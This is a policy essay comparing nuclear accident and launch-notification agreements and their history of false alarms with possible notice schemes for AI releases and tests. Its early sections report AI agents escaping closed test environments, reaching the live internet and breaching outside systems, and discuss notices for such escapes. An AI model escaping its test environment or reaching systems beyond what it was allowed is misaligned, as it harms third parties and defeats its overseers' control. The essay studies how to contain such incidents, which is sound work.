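The release of an AI model is public and doesn't look like an attack. The risk comes afterwards, if criminals use the model to attack banks or hospitals and the victims' government sees a sudden wave of intrusions that looks like a state campaign. A private warning a few weeks before the release could help that government interpret the intrusions and give it time to repair the flaws that the model is good at finding.

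Advance notice of a release would be most useful for an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. For most releases, it would add little to the company's announcement. It would also give a rival government commercially valuable information about the company's plans, possibly before the company's own shareholders had it.

### Tests in which agents may reach outside systems

Among AI tests, the practice of giving advance notice of missile launches best suits tests of hacking skills, because an AI agent that escapes the test can easily be mistaken for an intelligence service.

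Advance notice might have helped when Claude Mythos 5 strayed onto the live internet during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026. The institute knew the model, dates and machines involved, and if it had filed those details beforehand, another government that noticed the traffic could have asked the right people within hours. A US–China channel would not have carried this notice, because the tester was British. Britain would have needed its own line to China or an arrangement to pass the notice through the United States.

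Models from Meta and Google also breached outside systems in tests run by Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic had been using. Such cases suggest the testing company may be a better source of notices than the developer. The testing company decides when a test starts and how it is connected. One firm may also test for several developers, so a government could collect schedules from a handful of testers instead of every AI company.

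These breaches also show a weakness in copying Article 4, under which the duty to notify depends on where the launching country plans to send the missile. The planners of Anthropic's tests thought the environment was closed. If others believed the same, a duty to announce tests "expected to reach outside systems" would have produced no notices. The 1988 agreement suggests a better rule because it covers every strategic launch, including those meant to stay within the launching country's territory. An AI equivalent would cover every test of a listed dangerous ability, whether or not the tester expects it to reach outside systems.

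A single AI developer may run many thousands of tests, so one notice would have to cover a whole period of testing. The US–Russian scheme of 2000 would similarly have let one notice cover several launches. Only tests of the most capable models would need to be notified.

Advance notice would not have prevented any of the breaches, and it helps only when someone detects the intrusion, which victims often fail to do. It may be more useful for tests in which developers intend their agents to use the web. If developers had filed the test dates and the agents' network addresses beforehand, investigators might have traced the June probe of the Department of Education's website in an afternoon.

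### A sample notice

A notice on the pattern of 1988 would need a date, a place of origin and an area that the test might affect. It could read like this:

> The United States notifies the People's Republic of China that an American developer plans to test an AI model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, starting on 12 January 2027. The agents will run on computers in the western United States and will connect only from the network addresses listed below. The test takes place in a closed environment, and the agents have no authority to contact any outside system. If the environment fails, the systems most likely to be affected are public software registries and websites whose names resemble those of the practice targets. Any contact with a system in China would be unintended. A duty officer can stop the test at any hour if given the time of the contact and the address it came from.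 This notice is valid for four days from the planned date, and the United States will send no further message if the test is delayed within that time or canceled.

The notice does not include the developer's name, the model's name or any estimate of how well the model is likely to perform. It adds a duty officer to the fields in the 1988 agreement so that the recipient has someone to call, since a tester can usually end a run.

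The affected area is the hardest field to fill in. A missile's impact area follows from its course, and even a large circle excludes most of the world. An escaped agent can go anywhere on the internet, so an honest sender might have to write "any public website", which would tell the recipient very little. The list of addresses helps only partly, because an agent that takes over someone else's computer will continue from that computer's address. No list would have included the machines that ran Mythos 5's software package.

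Sending a second message after the test, as China and Russia do after a launch, would help the recipient treat the matter as closed. For missiles, 48 hours is enough, since everyone knows by then where the warheads fell. AI testers have taken months to discover that an agent escaped, so an early all-clear could easily be wrong and should state which records the tester had checked.

### What a notice tells a rival

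China's reluctance to give Washington launch notices probably comes partly from fear that they would prompt American intelligence to watch. A government that knows the day and the impact area can position ships, aircraft and satellites to record the flight. The 1988 terms limit this by allowing short notice, approximate submarine locations and impact areas as large as the sender wishes. Anyone with the right satellites can detect the launch without a notice, so a notice mostly gives them time to prepare.

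The objections to advance notice are stronger for AI tests than for missile launches. Other governments cannot see a hacking test that stays inside its environment, so each notice reveals something they would not have learned. A sudden run of notices would suggest that a new model was nearly ready. A spy could also learn from the dates when valuable weights were loaded on particular machines. A rival's hackers could time their own operations to fall within the announced window, hoping the victim would blame the test.

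Trump has made the political form of the objection. Asked about cooperation with China on AI in September 2026, on the day the two governments announced their incident channel, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. A president who thinks this way is unlikely to give Beijing a calendar of American training runs, and he would be right to refuse, because notice of training runs reveals the most about future capability and prevents no misunderstanding. His argument is weaker against notices of tests, since the sample notice above would teach a Chinese laboratory nothing about building a model.

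A government that found even this too revealing could send only a fingerprint of the notice, a short code calculated from the full text. The recipient could not recover the text from the code, and changing a single letter of the text would change the code. The sender would add a long random number to the text before calculating the code, so that the recipient could not identify the text by testing likely wordings. If an agent later appeared in a Chinese network, Washington would hand over the text and the number. Beijing could then repeat the calculation and confirm that the notice existed before the intrusion.

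Filing the fingerprint of a sealed notice before each test would answer the suspicion that Washington had invented the test as an excuse. It wouldn't help in the first hours, because the Chinese officials who found the agent would have nothing to compare it with until they asked Washington to open the notice. A dishonest government could also file fingerprints for dozens of imaginary tests and later open whichever notice best disguised an attack as a test. The two governments could discourage that by requiring every sealed notice to be opened after a year. By then the information would be much less useful to a competitor, and a government that had filed many notices for tests that never took place would find them hard to explain.

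## What notification did in nuclear false alarms and accidents

Between 1979 and 1995, American and Russian warning systems produced several serious false alarms, and a Soviet submarine sank with nuclear weapons aboard. Officers resolved the false alarms by comparing one sensor with another or by watching where the detected object went, and none ended because of a message from another government. The submarine accident is the only case in which a government gave prompt notice, and that government probably had reasons other than the 1971 agreement for doing so.

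### Coded messages for the 1971 duties

By 1979 the two governments had a faster way of giving notice than writing a letter. On 30 September 1976, five years after the agreement, they signed a protocol that let a short code on the hot line stand for a whole notice. Each code consisted of the word ATOM and a number, and both sides already held the full text that went with it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a secret paper for the White House, includes the list:

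| Code | Event |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile without a nuclear warhead, which may leave national territory in a direction that the other side could misread |
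| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident, in which the sender asks the other side to explain |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident, in which the other side might misread the sender's own actions |

The protocol filled some of the gaps in the nine articles. Article 3 does not require a reply, but under the protocol a government that received code 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send whatever information it had. The sender had to follow every code with details. Governments could also use code 444 to report a launch that had gone wrong, which they could not do with the advance notices under Article 4.

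The Defense Department's paper also describes how an ordinary message traveled. The president had to approve it, the White House sent the text to the Pentagon's command center, and an officer there called back to confirm it was authentic. A message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes. Translating an incoming government message had usually taken about ten minutes, and a code with an agreed text would presumably save that time. The Pentagon did not know how a message got from the Moscow terminal to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but it seemed to reach him very quickly.

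### The simulated attack of November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, falsely showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The pattern matched an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, according to Wright (2015), *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The system automatically passed the warning to other centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memorandum for President Jimmy Carter published by the National Security Archive. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

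The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) repeats an account of events in Washington by Robert Gates, later CIA director. Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asked for confirmation before calling him. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom reported that the other warning systems had detected no launches. The story may combine two nights, since the Arms Control Association dates the call to 3 June 1980, the night of another false alarm.

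NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. Its officers later told a senator that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow fed its data into the live display, and NORAD never managed to reproduce the fault.

Washington does not seem to have told Moscow about the alarm. Moscow probably learned of it from American newspapers, which reported it on 11 November. On 14 November Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered a secret message from Brezhnev to Carter, which called the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brezhnev was especially troubled by reports that the top American leaders had not known about the warning at the time.

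The American reply took almost three weeks. The State Department briefed the NATO allies first because it feared Moscow would use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. On 4 December a mid-level official handed the reply to a Soviet diplomat. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, had objected to this tone and thought the Soviets had reason to worry. Moscow answered on 19 December that it had written out of "profound and natural concern" and had not been looking for an argument.

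It is debatable whether the 1971 agreement required the United States to give notice. Article 3 applies when warning systems detect unidentified objects, and on 9 November the sensors had detected nothing, because the missiles existed only in a computer. But for several minutes the officers could not be sure of that, and American aircraft were taking off in response. Code 666 seems to fit best, since it let a government explain its own puzzling behavior, but using it was optional. Brezhnev's message resembled the request for information that Article 5 permits, but he sent it through an ambassador five days after the alarm, so it was more a complaint and a demand for reassurance than a means of preventing a war.

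### The faulty chip of June 1980

On 3 June 1980, computers at NORAD sent other American commands false warnings that submarines had launched missiles at the United States. In routine messages, a row of zeros meant no launches. This time twos replaced some of the zeros, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 missiles. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip and badly designed messages.

A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time than one from the Soviet Union. One American radar system could give three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off, which shows that the military had learned something from November. Another command aircraft took off in the Pacific after officers had already decided that the warning was false, and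 it stayed up for several hours. The alarm ended because the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing unusual.

NORAD kept running the faulty computers to find the cause, and on 6 June they produced almost the same warning. Some crews started their engines again, but the airborne command post stayed where it was, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that some unrelated fault could cause another false alert, and said they must rely on the people who read the data.

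The Soviets again had to ask about the alarms. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised them with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. Muskie replied that human judgment would keep a false signal from creating any danger of war. Both were ordinary diplomatic conversations held after the alarms were over.

Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, a question Muskie's answer did not cover. One official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. This risk is the strongest case for notice during a false alarm. The side with the fault can check its own sensors, but the other side sees only bombers preparing to fly, and a single code would have given it an explanation.

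### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had perhaps half an hour before any missiles would land. Soviet radars could confirm an attack only late in that time, so the officers had to judge the satellite warning without them.

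According to Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Petrov's crew then checked the equipment and found no malfunction, but the satellite image did not show the launches the computer had reported. Petrov also reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He reported a false alarm. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

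The initial alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military command, and Petrov reported his judgment up the same chain. Podvig mentions no message to Washington, either during the alarm or afterwards. A notice would have revealed to the Americans that difficult lighting could cause false alarms in the new satellites, which Soviet commanders would have hated to admit.

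Chatham House, a London research institute, has argued that the 1983 alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". In his account, the Soviet leadership would first issue a preliminary command, which connected the lines that could carry a launch order, and would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. He finds no evidence that anyone considered issuing even the preliminary command in 1983. His argument is persuasive, but it describes how the system was meant to work, and frightened leaders might not have followed the procedure.

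Earlier Soviet alarms give him some support. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data depicting a missile attack from China through the live computer to show a senior party official how the system worked. The alarm reached the General Staff. The early warning command canceled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have struck, and preparations for retaliation never began.

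### The loss of K-219

On 3 October 1986 missile fuel leaked and exploded in a launch tube of the Soviet submarine K-219, about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Bermuda. The boat carried 16 ballistic missiles with about 30 warheads. Three men died in the explosion and fire, and a fourth, Sergey Preminin, died after shutting down the reactors by hand. The crew put out the fire and a Soviet merchant ship took the submarine in tow, but the line broke, and K-219 sank three days after the explosion.

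Moscow told Washington on the day of the explosion, and President Ronald Reagan thanked Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, for sharing the information so quickly. Gorbachev proposed telling the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Soviet news agency TASS about the sinking as well, according to the record of a Politburo meeting published by the National Security Archive (2016). His colleagues feared that the Americans might salvage the wreck and study it, but Admiral Vladimir Chernavin reassured them that the design was out of date. The Soviet leaders might have been less willing to share the information if the boat had been new.

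There appears to be no published evidence that Moscow gave the notice under the 1971 agreement. The Archive's account does not mention the agreement. It attributes the openness to Gorbachev's upcoming meeting with Reagan in Reykjavik and to the Chernobyl reactor accident six months earlier, when Soviet secrecy had badly damaged the government's reputation.

The content of the notice also fits the agreement poorly. Article 2 applies to a possible detonation that could create a risk of war, but the public statement, which Bernews' *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019) prints, said that experts had found no risk of a nuclear explosion. Moscow would have told Washington the opposite by sending code 111. It could have used code 666 or the optional messages of Article 5, but it did not need either to get the thanks it wanted for its openness.

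The notice was prompt but perhaps incomplete. According to Bernews, Gorbachev played down the urgency and hid the Kremlin's suspicion that the United States had sabotaged the boat. The Archive, however, found that the Soviets did not regard American activity in the area as a provocation. Either way, the American government knew why Soviet ships were gathering near Bermuda, and it offered to help.

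### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

Scientists at the Andøya range in northern Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962 without causing an alarm in Moscow. The next rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger, about the size of the Trident II, an American submarine missile. It was part of a joint project with American scientists to study the northern lights.

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry sent neighboring countries its usual notice, which covered launches planned between 15 January and 10 February and the areas where rocket parts would fall. According to Norwegian officials, the note reached the Russian embassy, and Norway repeated the information through air traffic control channels on 16 January. Neither the 1971 agreement, to which Norway was not a party, nor the 1988 launch-notice rules covered a research rocket from a third country.

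The rocket took off on the morning of 25 January and flew toward the North Pole, rising to about 1,500 kilometers. That put it in view of the Russian early warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula. The operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty then sent the alert to the highest level, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

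The launch worried the crews because American submarines armed with Trident missiles sometimes patrolled those waters, as the former launch officer Bruce Blair explained in an interview for Frontline's *Russian Roulette*, and because a single missile exploding high in the atmosphere could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. Nikolay Devyanin, an expert on the warning system quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), said the officers also did not want to become scapegoats, as others had in 1987 after the German pilot Matthias Rust landed a light aircraft beside the Kremlin. So they followed the procedure they had practiced in drills.

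The radar also ended the alarm, because within minutes its operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, toward Spitsbergen. According to some Russian reports, the whole episode lasted about half an hour.

### Where the notice stopped

The crews had not seen the notice, but accounts differ on how far it got. The museum believes that a bureaucratic error kept it from reaching any Russian official. But Norway said at the time that officials at the Russian foreign ministry had assured its ambassador that the embassy had received the note, that the appropriate departments had it, and that Norway had followed the proper procedure. Podvig thinks it most likely that the message never reached the radar operators, and perhaps not the early warning command either.

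Alternatively, someone in the military may have noted the letter but treated it like the hundreds before it, without noticing how much bigger this rocket was. If so, the notice failed partly because earlier ones had been reliable and unremarkable.

Better delivery of the notice might not have been enough. Its dates spanned 27 days because the scientists had to wait for suitable weather, whereas a notice under the 1988 US–Soviet agreement is valid for only four days. Still, operators who knew that a large rocket would be launched north from Andøya some time that month would have had an explanation ready. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

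Moscow could also have sent Washington code 222 to request an urgent explanation. If the officers suspected that an American submarine had fired the rocket, they feared a war between the two countries, and Article 3, which bound Russia after the Soviet collapse, arguably required them to notify Washington. American scientists had helped to prepare the rocket, so Washington might have been able to explain it, though perhaps not while it was still in the air. Podvig records no such message.

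### How dangerous the 1995 alarm was

The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin said he had turned to his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's flight with his defense minister and generals. He also suggested that Norway and its allies might have been testing Russia's readiness, according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*. Many Western accounts start from Yeltsin's statement. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the episode the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. According to a history by EUCOM, the US military's European Command, a full alert reached Yeltsin, and Russian submarine commanders received orders to prepare for combat.

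Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) sets these accounts beside more skeptical ones. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 that it was "not a full strategic alert". Podvig doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin. No disinterested source with direct knowledge has confirmed to him that the briefcases were active that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. Podvig rates the danger at 3 out of 10, because Russian forces would not have launched in response to one missile.

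Several people had reasons to exaggerate the incident. The newspaper Kommersant argued that the war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak and that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. Izvestia reported that the officers who ran missile warning were trying to avoid being put under the Strategic Missile Forces, and that the incident let them show how useful they were. Early news was also unreliable. The Interfax news agency reported that Russian defenses had shot down the rocket, then withdrew the story within about an hour.

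The skeptical reading is better supported. None of these accounts establishes that the leadership issued the preliminary command required before a launch. But PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Moscow has never officially disclosed the details, and Podvig himself accepts that word of the launch reached some command center there. The Independent reported that the two governments settled the matter as an unfortunate "misunderstanding" after two meetings at the Russian foreign ministry. A correct notice, sent five weeks ahead, did not prevent the alarm, and for judging notification that matters more than the size of the danger.

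### What secrecy hides

These cases cannot show that notification never worked, because failures are more likely than successes to become public. When a notice prevents an alarm, duty officers recognize an expected rocket or ignore a track on a screen, and no one writes about it. Some of Norway's earlier launches may have been successes of this kind, although many of the rockets were too small to cause alarm.

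Hot line messages are mostly secret as well. The Defense Department's paper says that former presidents had chosen not to release information about their use of the line, except for the exchanges during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. Atomic Archive adds the 1973 war. Even the list of codes apparently stayed secret until the Carter library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A government may have sent one of the codes without any historian knowing. The Defense Department's paper says the two sides had used the line infrequently since 1967, which limits how many unknown successes there could have been in its first fourteen years, but not in later ones.

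The Soviet side is even harder to examine. Podvig writes that documents about accidents are "virtually nonexistent" and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the worst incidents are known. Some American alarms were also unknown to the public for decades, including one on 28 May 1980 that became known only in 2012. In a November 1979 memorandum, Shulman told his superiors that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence". The known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often notification fails, though they are better evidence of how it fails.

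### Three kinds of failure

The most common failure was to send no notice. Washington apparently volunteered nothing during the alarms of 1979 and 1980, and there is no known Soviet message from 1983. In 2022 Pakistan complained that it had received no warning of an Indian missile that landed on its territory. Embarrassment is part of the reason, and so is lack of time. On 3 October 1979 Odom received a report of a submarine missile off Oregon and wondered how to spend "the remaining four or five minutes". A president would have needed most of that time to approve and send a message, and the other government would have needed more time to answer. Staff in the command centers could compare their own sensors faster than any rival could reply.

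Another failure was to explain an alarm only after the danger had ended. The American reply of 4 December 1979 came 25 days after an eight-minute alarm. A late explanation can still affect how the other side reads the next alarm, so its tone matters more than that of an emergency message, which both sides would read for the facts. Washington used the reply to defend its reputation and left Moscow more annoyed than before. A plain account of the fault and the repair would also have been late, but it would have given Soviet officers a reason to be calm when American bombers started their engines the following June.

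In 1995 the notice was early and accurate, but it did not get from the office that received it to the people who needed it. Rules about when to send a notice cannot prevent this failure, because it happens after the notice is sent. Secrecy can make it more likely. American officials classified Brezhnev's 1979 message so tightly that only a few named people could read it. That restriction may suit a letter between leaders, but it would make a notice meant to help a radar crew useless.

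For an AI channel, the last step, from the recipient's office to the operators, needs as much design as the first. If Washington told China's foreign ministry that an American AI agent had escaped, the warning would be of little use until it reached the people running the hospital or power network at risk, who may work for a company that has never heard of the channel. Each government should decide beforehand which technical team receives each kind of notice, and that team should confirm receipt, since a ministry's confirmation proves only that the ministry has it. The notice should open with whatever is unusual about the event, so that an official who has read hundreds of routine ones does not file it with the rest. There should also be a version that operators without security clearances may read. Regular unannounced test messages, timed until an operator answers, would show before an emergency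 whether the system works.

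## Similar agreements between other nuclear powers

By 1979, the Soviet Union also had accident agreements with France and Britain, the other two nuclear powers in Europe. France and the Soviet Union concluded theirs, the *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), by exchanging identical letters on 16 July 1976. Britain signed a treaty with Moscow in 1977. India and Pakistan adapted the same duties after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

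Britain hesitated before following France. On 8 July 1976 the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked whether the government would propose a similar agreement, and a minister replied that it would study the French one first, according to Hansard (1976), the parliamentary record. Some months later the defence secretary, Fred Mulley, said that the implications required "the fullest consideration by all those concerned", according to Hansard's *Nuclear weapons east west agreement*. He did not name them, but Britain had more people to consult than France did, because British submarines carried American missiles and France had left NATO's military command in 1966. Britain signed on 10 October 1977.

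### What France and Britain kept

The French letters reduce the nine articles to four main points. Each side maintains its safeguards and improves them as it sees fit. Each notifies the other immediately of an accident or unexplained incident that could set off one of its nuclear weapons. Each tries to act in ways the other will not misread. Both use the direct line between the Élysée Palace and the Kremlin for urgent messages.

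The 1971 agreement requires notice when an event could create a risk of nuclear war, whereas the French-Soviet letters require notice if the other side could think it was likely to be harmed. An officer can judge the second condition more easily because he does not have to predict how a crisis would develop. The letters also limit the duty to the two parties' own weapons, so they avoid the doubt in Article 2 of the 1971 agreement about whether the duty covers a third country's weapon.

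France's agreement with the Soviet Union omitted the duty to render an errant weapon harmless, as well as the requirements to give notice of unidentified objects, interference with warning systems, and missile launches. The missing notice requirements mattered little because France had almost no missile warning network and its test missiles flew west over the Atlantic, away from the Soviet Union.

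The British agreement appears to follow much the same plan but cover more events. It adds unauthorized incidents and events that could create a risk of nuclear war other than through a detonation. Britain had a large warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, but it fed the American network, so a British promise to report the radar's detections would have involved American information.

Both agreements relied on existing hot lines, the French one from 1966 and the British one from 1967. In 1984 a defence minister told Parliament that Britain could use the London–Moscow line for any event "open to misinterpretation", and that the 1977 agreement "further clarified" the arrangements (Hansard (1984)). Britain could therefore have sent most of these warnings without the agreement, though it would have had no duty to. In 1987 the two governments agreed to replace the line's teleprinters with an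 encrypted fax link and to split the cost of the international sections (FCDO, *Agreement on the Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (1987)).

An exchange in the House of Commons on 14 December 1982 shows a gap between the agreements. The Soviet news agency Novosti had threatened instant retaliation if a "Euro-missile" hit the Soviet Union by accident, and an MP asked what would happen if a Soviet SS-20 missile went off by accident instead. The minister, Peter Blaker, answered that Britain, France and the United States each had procedures with Moscow for such a case, all "regularly tested" (Hansard (1982)). But the Euro-missiles due at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, belonged to the United States. If one of them had flown east by accident, the 1971 agreement would have required Washington to notify Moscow, even though the missile would have come from Britain and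 Britain would have been a likely target of the retaliation.

The same split between host and owner arose in 2026, when an American model reached the live internet during a British institute's tests. The nuclear agreements require the owner to give notice. This rule is simple, but it leaves the host government with no duty to report an accident, even if the host knows about it first.

### India and Pakistan

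India and Pakistan are neighbors, and a missile fired from one can reach the other within minutes. They have fought several wars and both claim Kashmir. In February 1999, nine months after their nuclear tests, their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum of understanding in Lahore. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could cause fallout harmful to both or lead to nuclear war between them. They also promised advance notice of ballistic missile tests and planned for experts to work out the details by the middle of the year. Meanwhile, Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir, and by May the two countries were fighting there.

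The detailed agreements came six and eight years later. Under the first, signed in Islamabad on 3 October 2005, each government must announce flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, launched from land or sea, at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. This duty applies whatever the missile's direction, unlike the one in Article 4 of the 1971 agreement. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometers from the border or the line dividing Kashmir, impact areas must be at least 70 kilometers away, and the planned path must not cross either line.

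The agreement between India and Pakistan does not cover cruise missiles, which fly like aircraft and can change course. On 11 August 2005, days after the two sides had settled the terms but before they signed, Pakistan tested its first Babur cruise missile without telling India and said it had no obligation to.

On 21 February 2007 the two governments signed the Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons, which is the closest of these texts to the 1971 model:

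| Agreement | Events that require immediate notice | Channel for urgent messages |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 | Possible detonation of a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects or interference with warning systems, if nuclear war could result | Washington–Moscow hot line |
| French–Soviet, 1976 | Accident or unexplained incident that could set off a party's own weapon and seem likely to harm the other | Élysée–Kremlin line |
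| British–Soviet, 1977 | Accident, or unauthorized or unexplained incident, that could set off a party's own weapon or otherwise risk nuclear war | London–Moscow line |
| India–Pakistan, 2007 | Accident with a party's own nuclear weapon that could cause fallout harmful to both, or nuclear war between them | Hotlines between foreign secretaries and between military operations chiefs |

The main addition is fallout. A burning warhead a few kilometers from the border might threaten villages on the other side without looking like an attack, and the 1971 wording would not have required the owner to report it. The owner's second duty changed accordingly, from rendering the weapon harmless to limiting the radiological consequences, which would include the kind of clean-up that followed the crash at Palomares.

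The 2007 agreement is narrower than the Lahore memorandum in another way, because it covers accidents but does not mention unauthorized or unexplained incidents. Neither government seems to have explained the change. Reporting unauthorized use would mean admitting that someone had taken control of a weapon, which both governments may be very reluctant to do. Dropping "unexplained" matters more in practice, because a government could now wait until it was sure an accident had happened before notifying the other.

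The 2007 agreement also lasts only five years at a time. The two governments extended it in 2012 and 2017, despite a bad period in their relations. The 2017 extension ran out in February 2022, and it is less clear from public statements whether they renewed it. A renewal on the usual terms would run until February 2027. The five-year limit has the advantage that officials have to look at the agreement regularly, unlike the 1971 text, which has unlimited duration, but it also lets a government abandon the agreement by doing nothing.

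### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew from northern India and came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometers inside Pakistan, in less than seven minutes. It carried no explosive warhead and killed nobody, but it damaged property.

Pakistan's air force had begun tracking the missile while it was still on the Indian side of the border. The next evening a military spokesman described the flight at a press conference and asked India to explain it, and the foreign ministry summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad. India made its first public statement on 11 March, two days after the launch. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced a high-level inquiry.

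Neither of the two detailed agreements required India to say anything sooner. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. The 2007 agreement covers accidents relating to nuclear weapons, and India treats the BrahMos as a conventional weapon. The Lahore memorandum comes closer to covering the launch. It commits the two governments to report any accidental incident that could lead to nuclear war, which, read literally, could include one involving a conventional missile, although the surrounding text deals with nuclear weapons. A 1991 agreement on airspace also requires the air force responsible for an accidental violation to investigate it and report the results without delay, but the two governments wrote it for aircraft.

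India could have warned Pakistan without any of these. The two armies' directors-general of military operations have a hotline, which they use regularly, and the foreign secretaries have another. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that India did not use the military hotline, and that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back before concluding that something had gone wrong. If that is right, Pakistani officers worked out for themselves what a phone call would have told them, much as American and Soviet officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1983.

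India could hardly have called before the missile landed, but an early call could still have affected Pakistan's decision about whether to respond. India had reasons to hesitate, because its officials may not have known at first where the missile had come down, and calling would have meant admitting that a crew had lost control of one of the country's best-known weapons. But Pakistan had tracked the whole flight on radar, so India could not have hidden it by staying silent.

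Pakistan asked for a joint investigation. It also asked India why it had not informed Pakistan at once, whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and why that had not worked, and whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance. India investigated alone. On 15 March its defence minister told Parliament that India was reviewing its procedures, and in August the air force announced that it had dismissed three officers for not following them. Pakistan rejected this as inadequate. Answers to some of Pakistan's questions emerged only in 2024, when the air force told a court in Delhi, in a case brought by one of the dismissed officers, that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached.

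Both governments therefore treated the accident as a matter of blame, and they did not extend the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles or the 2007 agreement to conventional missiles. The existing mechanisms survived, however. In May 2025, when the two countries attacked each other's air bases, India fired BrahMos missiles deliberately, and a call between the countries' directors-general of military operations led to the ceasefire. On 1 January 2026 they exchanged lists of their nuclear installations, as they have every year since 1992 under an older promise not to attack those sites.

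The most useful lesson of March 2022 for AI is that it would be safer to define the duty to notify by how an incident looks to the other side than by the type of system involved. Officials had defined the duty by type of weapon, and the accident involved a type they had left out. A duty that covered only incidents with "frontier models", or only those with military systems, could fail in the same way, since the agent that strays into a foreign network may be an ordinary commercial one. The safer test would have been easy to apply on 9 March, when an Indian officer could have seen that Pakistan might take the missile for an attack.

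### Why the United States and China have no such agreement

The United States and China have never signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Their leaders have had a hotline since 1998, but neither country has promised to use it for any particular kind of nuclear event. China has a binding commitment to give notice of missile launches only with Russia.

Chinese officials have given several reasons for holding back from nuclear risk talks. They say that the countries with the largest arsenals must act first, and that China keeps its forces to a minimum and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In February 2024 China called on the nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty on no first use, which it regards as a better way to reduce risk. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. According to American officials, their Chinese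 counterparts also object in private that crisis arrangements are like seat belts for a speeding driver, because they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China.

The United States has said it wants more notification, and it made proposals on missile launches at an arms control meeting in November 2023. By the US account, China gave no substantive answer. The United States refuses to pledge no first use because its allies rely on American nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear attacks, and officials have questioned how China's no-first-use pledge fits with the rapid growth of its arsenal.

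Unequal arsenals are a weak argument against an accident agreement in particular, because a country that reports one of its own weapons has gone astray does not reveal how many others it has. Britain and France both found the duties acceptable, although in 1977 they had a few hundred warheads each and the Soviet Union had more than 20,000.

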